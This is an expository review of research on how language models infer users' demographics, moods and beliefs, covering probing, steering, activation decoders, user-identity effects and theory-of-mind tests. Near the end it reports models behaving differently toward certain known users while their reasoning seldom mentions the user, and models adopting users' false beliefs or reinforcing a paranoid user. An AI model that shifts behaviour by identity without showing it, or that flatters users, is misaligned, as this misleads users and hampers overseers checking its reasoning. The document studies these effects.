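To train probes that distinguish the user from other people mentioned, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, wrote 2,500 prompts in which a user states their gender, race and class outright and also mentions somebody with different attributes. One begins "Hi there, I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." A probe that merely detected talk of wealth would fail on this prompt, because it has to assign the poverty to the user and the wealth to the neighbour. In three of the four open models tested, the probes ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other more than 98% of the time. In the smallest model, the figure was over 92%. Performance stayed high on prompts designed to confuse the two people, such as one where a poor user's rich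 neighbour thinks the user is wealthy.

They then applied the same probes to users who gave only an indirect clue. In Magistral, a French model, the probes used first names alone to separate users with typically male names from those with typically female names, scoring 0.989, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When users mentioned their jobs, the gender readings closely followed the share of women in each occupation, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. The class readings followed wages less closely, at 0.40 to 0.70. Food, sports and clothing also moved the readings, mostly in the direction that Americans in an earlier survey would have expected.

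This design is less exposed to Garg's criticism than the role-played conversations. A word counter trained on sentences like "I'm a woman" would have little basis for guessing the gender of a user who says only "I work as a plumber." The probe succeeds because the language model already associates plumbers with men, probably from its training text. For OLMo, whose training data are public, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the gender readings for occupations correlated at about 0.8 with how often the training text showed women in those jobs.

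The published tests of jobs and names all have the user speaking about themselves, so they don't show whether "my sister is a nurse" would also change what a model infers about the user's gender. It might, because words like "nurse" carry associations with gender whoever the nurse is. The prompts were also artificial, and each attribute had only two values.

Steering gives some further support for a connection to the user. The models answered questions about the person in the conversation, such as whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria. Pushing the activations along the race direction gradually moved the answers from one country to the other. The question itself relies on a stereotype, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti admit, but it asks about the user rather than a topic.

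### When a stereotype outweighs what the user has said

An inference from someone's job or hobbies is a guess based on what is common in a group, and a sensible person would drop it once told otherwise. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether models drop such guesses when the user contradicts them.

Neplenbroek and colleagues objected to the role-played conversations of Chen and colleagues because the model that invented the users mostly conveyed their attributes through stereotypes. This made it impossible to separate the effect of a stereotype from that of other information. Neplenbroek and colleagues instead built 14,000 conversations from templates. The user opens with a neutral greeting or states an attribute, such as being 16, then asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or personal traits over six rounds. Each item is either neutral,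 like bread, or stereotypically linked to a group, like miso soup. The researchers trained probes only on the opening messages, which mention none of these items, and gave the probes a "no information" option.

All three models tested, from the Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, retained much of what users said about themselves. They also picked up on stereotyped cues. When a user stated no race but mentioned items associated with Asian people, the probe for Gemma classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time by the end of the conversation, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The comparison with neutral conversations is essential because probes can give odd results on text unlike their training data. For both Gemma and Llama, for example, the age probe drifted towards "child" even when the user had mentioned only neutral items such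 as bread and water.

In some conversations, users stated their identity and then mentioned interests stereotypically associated with another group. For example, a man might introduce himself as a man and ask about clothing design. Stating an identity usually reduced the effect of the stereotypes but often didn't remove it. For Llama, the probe assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Results were worse for Gemma with several groups, including non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. The probe assigned these users to the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and to the group they had named in 24% to 39%.

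Most real conversations wouldn't contain six stereotyped requests in a row, and the stereotypes were largely American, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens to actual users. They do show that a model's reading of its user can change during a conversation, as it should, but that the change can be for the worse. The bakery owner might say she has twenty years' experience in accounting, and a model might still drift back towards treating her as a beginner because of how she writes. Nobody has tested that case, but these results make such an error plausible.

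Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by steering the models' activations. Steering towards the identity a user had stated worked well, and the models then treated that group as the most likely one in more than 77% of conversations. Steering towards "no information" for users who hadn't stated an identity made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often when answering questions that drew on the user's background.

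### Why asking the chatbot is a poor test

In experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, chatbots rarely revealed what they had inferred about a user when asked directly. After conversations full of interests stereotypically associated with a group, the models named that group in at most 2% of answers to questions such as "What is my race?" Indirect requests revealed more. When asked for a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture, Llama described Korean street food and K-pop, although the user had never mentioned Korea.

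Post-training probably explains part of this, since it teaches models to avoid guessing people's race or gender. But sometimes a model does give an answer, and the answer doesn't match what its activations encode. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users and Know It*, a blog post about a similar experiment on age, the activations strongly encoded the user's age group, but the model tended to answer "child". Steering the activations towards the right age group made its answers more accurate. So a chatbot's activations may encode information about its user even when it reports having none, and a confident description of the user could also be made up.

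### Describing activations in words

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. To discover that a model had judged the bakery owner desperate for reassurance, they would have to think of that possibility first and collect labelled examples. This is a serious limitation, because her age and gender probably affect the reply she gets less than her mood, her hopes and what she believes about her finances.

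In *LatentQA* (2024), researchers inserted a language model's activations into a copy of that model and trained the copy to answer questions about them in ordinary language. They could then ask about things for which nobody had built a probe. Given only the activations from a user's message, the trained copy was better than GPT-4 at uncovering the hidden instructions behind a conversation, even though GPT-4 could read both the message and the reply.

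*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to what a model assumes about its user. The paper comes from Transluce, a research laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems. The assumptions it covers go beyond demographics. In one example, a model infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's unfounded fears. The researchers report that their decoder gives better answers about the user than questioning the model directly, and that it works in contexts it wasn't trained on. It also predicts how the model's behaviour changes when researchers edit its internals. This last result matters most, because a decoder that only generated plausible descriptions would not be expected to predict the effects of an edit.

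These decoders have a harder version of Garg's problem, because a decoder is a whole language model and can reason in ways that a linear probe hardly can. If the activations preserve the words "I haven't slept", the decoder may conclude that the user is anxious even if the original model never did. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), a later project that uses the training data from Choi and colleagues, limits this by passing the information through a short list of active concepts. This leaves the decoder less of the original text to reason from, though it doesn't prevent reasoning altogether. The researchers found that the method still identified user attributes accurately, and did better than either direct questioning or the *LatentQA* approach.

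Anthropic developed a method that needs no questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns a list of activations into a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from those paragraphs alone. Training reduces the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², the squared distance between the original list h and the list AR(z) rebuilt from the description z. Leaving out something important makes the rebuilding worse, so training rewards informative descriptions. The researchers score the result on a scale where 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activations and 1 means a perfect rebuild. Their versions for Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

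The descriptions include traits of the user that one could infer from the context, such as gender or occupation. The method tends to get the general theme of the text right but often invents false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust claims more when they recur over several tokens. They also warn that the describing model could make its own inferences, as other decoders can.

Their most interesting case is an inference that the text didn't support. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation it switched to Russian, and the descriptions of its activations suggested that it took the user for someone whose first language was Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the descriptions already referred to Russian before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. They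 found a similar pattern in four other conversations, each with a different language.

The descriptions led the researchers to suspect the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. Training on such examples would reward a model for guessing what language an English-speaking user "really" spoke, and the model had apparently learned to guess from almost no evidence.

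The wording of the messages can't easily explain this inference, because they contained so little to justify it. The replies and the faulty training data also independently support it. This evidence doesn't quite prove that the model represented a Russian person, since activations that meant only "the answer will be in Russian" might have produced a similar description that included an invented user. But the training examples make it believable that the model represented such a person, because the language of each reply depended on who had originally written the message.

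## Whether the inferred user changes the reply

A model's activations preserve many details of a conversation, and most of them don't affect the next word. If a bakery owner asks about her rent, her spelling might hint at her age, but the model could give the same answer to someone thirty years younger.

Comparing the replies that older and younger users receive doesn't show whether the model's inference about age changed them, because the two groups also write about different things. Steering, as Chen and colleagues used it, avoids this problem by keeping the conversation the same. But a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model's output, so researchers should compare their push with one of the same size in a random direction. They should also check what else their push changed, since a direction meant to represent income may also represent education.

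Researchers can also change the text, asking the same question after a different name or conversation. This works even for models whose activations outsiders can't examine. But if the answers differ systematically, that shows only that the name or conversation affected them, not necessarily through an inference about the user.

### Writing a different user into the activations

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for reading and overwriting a model's representation of its user. The method targets what the model would answer about the user, whether or not the answer is true. This makes sense, because a model that mistakes a woman for a man would presumably act on that mistake.

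They first give the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user. The questions cover 13 attributes, including gender, income, emotional state and whether the user wants the truth or only confirmation. The researchers record the probability that the model assigns to each option, such as 80% for "university" and 20% for "school", and call these probabilities the model's beliefs. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they rotate the options, vary the wording and average the results.

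They then take two copies of the model and keep the weights of both fixed. One copy reads the conversation. The researchers take its activations at the last token, a list h₁ of 4,096 numbers from a single layer, and multiply the list by a matrix A to compress it to 128 numbers:

v = A h₁

The other copy receives only a question about the user and never the conversation. The researchers use another matrix, B, to expand the 128 numbers to full length, and add the result to this copy's activations h₂:

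h₂′ = h₂ + B v

Training adjusts A and B, and nothing else, until the copy that hasn't read the conversation gives nearly the same probabilities as the model gave after reading it. The researchers measure the remaining disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(b ‖ b̂) = Σ bᵢ log(bᵢ / b̂ᵢ)

Here b is the original set of probabilities and b̂ is the copy's. If the copy gave 50% to each education level in the example above, the divergence would be 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It would be zero if the probabilities matched. The copy has access to the conversation only through the 128 numbers, so whatever it gets right about this particular user must come from them.

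To change a belief, the researchers average the 128 numbers separately over conversations where the model took the user for a man and those where it took the user for a woman, then subtract one average from the other. They add the difference to the model's activations through B and ask the multiple-choice questions again. The flip rate is the share of answers that change. They tested 86 such changes on 50 conversations each. They compared the method with ordinary steering, which uses the full activations, and with pushes in random directions. For each method, they tried the same range of strengths and reported the best result.

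| Model | Belief Self-Distillation | Ordinary steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The random pushes had the largest effect on Qwen, where they changed more than a quarter of the answers. The method still did much better than chance in all three models. It also depended on the learned matrix B. In Llama, replacing B with a random matrix made the results worse for 85 of the 86 changes.

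The edits were not very precise. In Llama, they also changed 37% of the answers about the twelve attributes the researchers weren't trying to alter. Some of this spillover may be reasonable, since a person who revised a guess about somebody's income might also revise a guess about their education. But it means that when a reply changes after an edit to income, the cause may be a change in some other attribute.

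A larger limitation is that the flip rate counts multiple-choice answers *about the user*, which A and B learned to reproduce. A model that gives a different answer about the bakery owner's income won't necessarily give her different business advice. For open-ended replies, Holmov and colleagues mostly offer examples, such as a different film recommendation after a change to the inferred user. They also report that a model's impression of its user's intentions affects whether it refuses a request. The method therefore gives strong evidence that researchers can change what a model would say about its user, but weaker evidence about how much its everyday advice would change as a result.

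### Why users who describe themselves are a poor substitute

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on users who describe themselves work in ordinary conversation. They put statements such as "I don't have much money" in front of unrelated requests and trained probes on the activations. The probes for Llama scored 0.99 out of a possible 1 on similar messages, but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where random guessing would have scored about 0.34. The results for the other two models were almost the same. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the messages with explicit statements.

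This is a problem for the 2025 study of stereotypes, which trained its probes on users who said who they were. It is a smaller problem for Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, because their probes transferred to first names and jobs.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the older probes, however. On natural conversations, Holmov and colleagues counted a probe as right when it agreed with the model's own multiple-choice answer. If the activations represented a female user but the model chose "male" when forced to answer, a probe that read "female" would count as wrong. Part of the drop might therefore reflect disagreement between two measures of what the model infers about its user. Even so, a nearly perfect score on "I'm a woman" is weak evidence of how well a probe reads someone who never mentions their gender.

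### The same question after different conversations

The most realistic tests involving ordinary users start from real conversations with chatbots. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 conversations from 1,396 people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. They added the same questions to the end of every conversation, then gave it to two open models, Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The questions asked for medical, legal or salary advice, information about government benefits, or facts about politically charged subjects. A doctor had confirmed that the right answers to the medical questions didn't depend on who was asking.

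The models' answers depended on the user's inferred identity. On some topics, the answers to more than half of the questions differed by a statistically significant amount between Black and white users or between women and men. Both models recommended lower salaries to most non-white groups, and older users got more politically conservative answers.

These results are less alarming than they sound. With thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The largest average salary gap between ethnic or gender groups was just over $400. For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of each answer, which can shift without changing the answer the user would read.

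They attribute the differences to models inferring identity from the way people write, but they didn't test that explanation against others. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) did so in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. They used the same kind of question with three models, added more than 26,000 conversations from another dataset, and recorded the answers the models actually gave. The significant salary differences between the most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On yes-or-no subjects, the groups furthest apart received different answers to at most about two of 50 questions. By contrast, two individual conversations could lead to salary recommendations $20,000 apart.

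The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's demographic group did. In Llama, earlier talk of luxury travel went with higher salary recommendations, and talk of budgets or job hunting went with lower ones. For Gemma, the researchers compared pairs of users directly:

| Average difference in recommended salary | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
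| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds nearly $200 to the average difference, while changing the group adds at most $25. The models were also poor at inferring who the users were. Kimi K2.6, a large recent model, inferred only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency, better than always guessing the most common category would. Probes on two smaller models did only slightly better than guessing.

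A model can still give groups different advice without representing the groups. Younger users talk about job hunting more often, and those conversations lead to lower salary recommendations, so younger users get slightly lower recommendations on average. The effect on someone asking what pay to request is much the same whether her age or her topic lowered the figure.

It does matter for deciding whether the model has a picture of her. Neplenbroek and colleagues make a good case that inferred gender or ethnicity isn't the main cause, but their results don't exclude other inferences about the user. Someone who has just planned a luxury holiday probably looks rich, and the model may recommend a higher salary for that reason. The researchers didn't test inferred wealth. Editing that inference while leaving the holiday in the conversation would help show whether the higher salary comes from the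 inference or from the holiday text itself.

### How much depends on the cue

To test whether a model treats women differently, researchers have to convey that the user is a woman, for example through a name, a direct statement or a real conversation. The choice of cue affects the conclusion. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six such cues in seven models, collecting more than ten million responses. It looked for significant differences by age, gender and ethnicity in eight sets of questions, giving 24 combinations for each cue.

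Only one of the 24 combinations showed a difference when the user's name appeared in the hidden instructions, compared with nine when the model had real conversations and 20 when the user stated the attribute outright. On questions from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the gap between Black and white users also changed direction depending on whether the model had their past conversations or an explicit statement of their race.

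Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats a user's explicit statement of an attribute as a request to take it into account. This is plausible, since people don't usually state their age before a question unless they think it is relevant. If they are right, experiments with explicit statements mostly measure how models respond to being told an attribute, and probably overstate how much replies change for users who say nothing about themselves.

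In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) similarly found, using 14.8 million prompts, that the type of cue used to signal a user's race affected a model's answers more than the race itself. They measured how each cue shifted the model's answers from what it would have said without the cue. The shifts for Black and white users were almost identical when the type of cue was the same, with a correlation of about 0.98. The correlation was only 0.66 for users of the same race when the type of cue differed.

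They also asked the models to guess each user's race. GPT-5.2, the newest of the three models, identified Black users 99% of the time when the prompt stated their race, about 10% of the time from African American dialect, and less than 2% of the time from a real conversation. OLMo-2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger differences in its answers than in the other two models' answers. The dialect changed OLMo-2's advice even though the model showed no sign of having inferred the user's race.

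### Inferences that a model doesn't apply

A model can also infer something about a user and give the same advice anyway. In the analysis by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.2's guess about a user's race had no detectable relation to its medical or legal advice. However, it recommended salaries about $1,200 higher for users it classed as Black than for users it classed as white. This correlation doesn't prove that the guess caused the higher figure, but the results suggest that a model can use an inference for one kind of question and ignore it for another.

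Informal tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 in August 2026 found a similar gap between the stereotypes a model holds and those it applies to its user. In stories, the models gave a character called José an income of about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both. In another test, Gemini recommended a salary of $147,500 to a user who had mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and $145,000 to one who worked double shifts. It then guessed that the first earned at least $800,000 and the second around $85,000. Book recommendations did vary with the tone of the request. A cheerful message with emojis tended to get romance novels, and a blunt one got thrillers and science fiction.

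One possible explanation is that post-training discourages models from using gender or class where this would look like discrimination, but not where it would look like catering to someone's taste. This is only a guess, and the tests were small. Gemini estimated the incomes only when asked after it had given the salary advice, so it may not have worked them out beforehand. Emojis convey mood as well as hinting at gender, and the mood could explain the romance novels.

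A user's inferred politics can also affect the reply. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, then asked it eight questions about other subjects. Replies to the "Republican" referred more often to the economy and local matters, while replies to the "Democrat" referred more often to democracy and global matters. Eight questions are too few to show how large the effect is, because every reply is partly random, but the results suggest that ChatGPT extended a user's views on a few subjects to others the user hadn't mentioned.

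### Users whom the model recognises

A few people have written or appeared in enough public text for a model to recognise their names. *User awareness in frontier models*, a Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), tested whether this recognition affects how a model behaves. The study used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which puts a logged-in user's email address into the context. The model therefore didn't have to infer a name from writing style, but it could draw on what it already knew about the person.

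The researchers made up contexts for 280 identities, in four groups of 70. One group consisted of well-known people in AI, many of whom work on safety. Another had invented names but the same employers, which made it possible to separate the effect of a famous name from that of, say, an Anthropic address. The others were celebrities from outside AI and ordinary Americans. Each identity went through about 100 items in each of four tasks:

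- choosing what to do in an ethical dilemma and stating how confident the model was that it would really act that way;
- estimating its chance of solving a difficult exam question;
- grading another answer out of 10;
- responding to requests that were borderline harmful.

None of these tasks should depend on who is asking, and on average the user's identity had little effect. With well-known AI people, Claude's stated confidence in its own behaviour was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users, its estimated chance of solving the exam questions was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. The shifts were in the same direction but smaller with the invented colleagues, so both the employer and the name seem to have contributed. Claude refused borderline requests from the well-known people about as often as from anyone else.

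The effects were much larger for a few individuals. The largest overall was for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Claude's confidence in its own behaviour was 5 points lower with her, and it reasoned before answering in 25 percentage points more of the trials. The 5-point drop is nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users, mainly because Claude's average confidence varies so little among them. Five points would be hard to notice in a conversation. Zhong and colleagues stress that the results are not evidence about the people themselves, and they found no evidence that anybody had sought special treatment.

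To test whether this was specific to Claude Sonnet, they ran the dilemmas and the grading on 24 models from six families, comparing Askell with four invented users. Stated confidence was lower with Askell in 22 models, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. No model was significantly more confident with her. They also repeated most of the full experiment on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and found that the people with the largest effect were different. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked first and Askell 45th.

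This is a cleaner test than comparing real conversations, because the questions stayed the same and only the identity changed. It shows that a user's identity can alter a reply even when it should be irrelevant. However, the researchers mostly measured the models' own statements about their confidence or the quality of an answer. They didn't test whether the models performed worse for some users than for others.

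A user also couldn't easily detect the effect by reading the reasoning that many models produce before they answer. In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in less than 1% of trials, although the researchers could see only summaries of it. Across the 24 models, such mentions have become rarer in most model families. Claude Opus 4.5 referred to the user in 30% of its reasoning texts, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did so in under 2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception, at 63%. The shifts in behaviour haven't shrunk in the same way, so a developer who checked only the reasoning of the newer GPT and Claude models might wrongly conclude that the user's identity no longer affected their behaviour.

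## Whether a model tracks what its reader believes and how the reader will react

Bender, Gebru and colleagues denied that language models model the reader's state of mind, and findings about a user's age, sex or income don't address that claim. To refute it, one would need evidence that a model tracks what users believe, especially where they are mistaken, or that it anticipates how they will react to a reply it hasn't written yet.

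Researchers can tell whether a model is tracking a person's belief or the facts only when the two differ. If the bakery owner correctly believes that flour has become more expensive, a model can answer questions about her belief from the price of flour alone.

### The bag of popcorn

Psychologists have used false-belief tests with children since the 1980s. In one version, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. The child must then say what Sam believes is in the bag. The right answer is chocolate, because Sam has only the label to judge by, but a child who can't yet separate Sam's view from the facts will answer popcorn.

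The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave this story to GPT-3.5 and had it continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. When the sentence described what Sam saw on opening the bag, it gave "popcorn" 100%. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that models published before 2020 solved almost none of 40 such tasks, while a January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people.

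Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the stories slightly and got very different results. When he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she believed it held chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she believed had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket, but it predicted the same for Mark. Ullman also found that an accidental double space in one prompt had changed the model's answer about which food Sam loved eating.

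Ullman compares this to a machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, which suggests that it memorised the easy answers rather than mastered 99% of multiplication. The comparison is fair if the models' failures really concern beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time and concluded that models often miss the everyday inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. That would be a gap in reasoning about containers more than about minds, but it can't explain the failure on the story of the trusted friend, which states outright that Sam believes the friend.

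Kosinski's later version of the study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), was much stricter. Each task had a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model passed a task only if it got all eight right, so one that had just learned to name whatever is *not* in the bag would fail. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, again matching six-year-olds. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the stories from scratch, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

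### How later models do

In 2024, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people and found GPT-4 at or above the human level on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. GPT-4 did worse at recognising when a character had said something tactless by mistake. Follow-up tests showed that it could draw the inference but was too cautious about committing to a conclusion.

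*XToM* (2025) includes questions about what the participants in a short conversation believe. On the English version, GPT-3.5 scored 44% and GPT-4o scored 94%. Reasoning step by step raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen-3-235B from 73% to 99.7%, and DeepSeek R1 scored 98%. All of these models except GPT-3.5 answered at least 99% of the factual questions correctly, so Qwen's lower score without reasoning was specific to beliefs.

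Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, designed stories to rule out the shortcuts that Ullman had exposed. In one, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. The researchers varied the order of events, so that repeating the last colour mentioned wouldn't work, and always included two colours, so that copying the only colour wouldn't work either. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. Among small open models, those with about 3 billion weights failed and those with about 7 billion succeeded. Including two colours mattered in a harder test about what one character thinks another believes, where a 3-billion-weight model scored 94% when the story contained one colour and 28% when it contained two.

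None of these models is among the newest, and later ones are probably no worse at simple stories, so such stories no longer separate good models from bad ones. Base models still have trouble with them. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested two families of open models and found that every model did best when the character had the same information as an onlooker. The largest, with 13 billion weights, did only slightly better than chance when the character's false belief was left implicit.

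Inferring a belief is also easier than predicting what somebody will do because of it. On BigToM, a set of short stories about everyday situations, GPT-4 named the character's false belief 98% of the time but chose the resulting action only 81% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 69% on beliefs and 19% on actions. These results are also old, but the gap matters here because predicting how a reader will react to a reply means predicting what she will do.

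### What the correct answers look like inside a model

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for beliefs in the activations of Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a coworker swaps for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether the statement was true and whether Noor would think it true.

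Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that carries information from one token to another. Probes on many heads predicted whether the statement was true. Most predicted Noor's view no better than chance, but some in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. Zhu and colleagues interpret the information about whether the statement was true as the model's own belief. This description is generous, since the probes detect only what the story presents as fact.

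They also used these directions for steering. When a character held a false belief, Mistral chose the right one of two answers only 33% of the time, because it tended to give the true answer instead of the one that fit the belief. Pushing its activations towards "the character believes this, but it is false" raised the figure to 66%, while a push in a random direction left it at 33%. The false-belief push lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%, but it raised the share of stories for which Mistral got both versions right from 31% to 58%, so it did more than reverse the model's answers.

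Zhu and colleagues showed that the information is there and that it matters. How a model gets from a story to a belief is the subject of Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They studied stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the model has to answer "unknown" if a character has no way of knowing what is inside. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the process has four steps when neither character can see the other:

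1. The model tags each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the cup is the second object, and so on.
2. At the word "beer", it stores Bob's tag and the bottle's tag alongside a tag meaning "first drink". At "coffee", it stores the tags for Carla and the cup alongside "second drink".
3. The question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" brings copies of Carla's tag and the cup's tag to the final token. The model finds the earlier word where those two tags are stored together and retrieves "second drink".
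4. The model uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee", and answers with it.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 "lookbacks". They work rather like a library slip, which records where a book is kept while the book stays on its shelf until somebody needs it.

Their best evidence comes from copying activations between two stories. In the story above, the correct answer was coffee, while a second story introduced Carla first and gave her tea. The researchers copied the activations at the final token from the second story into the first. If those activations had contained the answer, the model would have switched to tea. Between layers 34 and 52 it switched to beer, which was wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the copied activations held the tag "first drink", since beer was the first drink in the original story. From layer 56 onwards, copying produced tea, because by then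 the model had retrieved the word itself.

Another lookback deals with who saw what. If the story states that Bob can observe Carla, the model gives that sentence its own tag and carries a copy forward to the question. When the model processes the question, it uses the copy to look back at the sentence and retrieve information about Carla, apparently her order tag. What Carla did can then affect the answer about Bob. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which one character couldn't see the other and replaced the activations of the sentence about visibility with those from a story in which they could. The answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Replacing only that sentence's activations worked in layers 10 to 23, and replacing only the question's activations worked after layer 31. In between, they had to replace both, as one would expect if the two copies of the tag need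 to match.

The stories are very simple, and the researchers used only those that the model had answered correctly. In these stories, a character who sees nothing has no belief, rather than a false one. However, Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism extends to BigToM, where characters such as Noor hold false beliefs.

Steele and colleagues examined false beliefs using texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found one small part of the activations that held a colour, and altering it changed answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief. Other parts, active at the question, determined whether the model answered from Anna's point of view or from the facts. These findings qualify the idea that models keep separate representations of their own beliefs and other people's. Models can tell the two apart, but in these tests they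 did so when answering the question, without storing them separately.

### From characters to the user

A chatbot's user resembles a story character in some ways, since the model receives her words as text and could look back at them as it looks back at Bob's beer. But a chat has no narrator to establish the facts, as a story's narrator does by stating that the bag holds popcorn, whatever Sam thinks. When the bakery owner writes that her figures are complete, her message is evidence about both her beliefs and the figures, and the model has to determine how much to rely on it for each.

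Models have been worse at tracking what their users believe than what characters in stories believe. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, found that models scored 80.7% on tasks about a third person's beliefs but 54.4% on tasks about beliefs that the user expressed in the first person. When a user said she believed a false claim, the models often failed to acknowledge that she believed it. They may have been correcting the claim instead of answering the question about her belief. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) followed this up by varying the verb and requiring, permitting or forbidding fact-checking. As its title suggests, the wording makes a difference. The low score may therefore reflect a trained habit of correcting people more than an inability to represent what they believe.

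Models also make the opposite mistake and adopt the user's false belief. When they do this on factual questions, they may be treating her claim as information about the world, rather than recognising it as her belief and trying to please her. Two studies from October 2026 suggest this explanation. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated a user's disagreement from the answer she proposed, and found that the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the effect on short factual answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that models also revise their answers in response to claims from other sources, and still defer to users when nobody's approval is at stake. It also found that the same internal components support deferring to users and updating on other sources.

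The most direct test of whether a model tracks the user's own belief is in a blog post, *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025). It used 121 claims that people often get wrong, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. GPT-5-mini played users who believed the claim, disbelieved it or were unsure, and who were supposed to show this without stating it. After three to six turns about something else, the user returned to the subject with a neutral question. A probe was then used to identify the user's original view from the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at the end of that question. The probe was right 81.7% of the time on claims that weren't in its training data, compared with 57.9% for a classifier based on word frequencies and about 33% expected from random guessing.

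The author next blocked the model's attention from the final token to the user's opening message and retrained the probe. The probe's accuracy fell to between 38% and 40%, while a second probe, which read whether the claim was true, stayed above 80%. So the model mostly retrieved the user's belief by attending back to her first message, much as the model in Prakash and colleagues' study attended back to the story, rather than carrying it forward in a form the probe could read.

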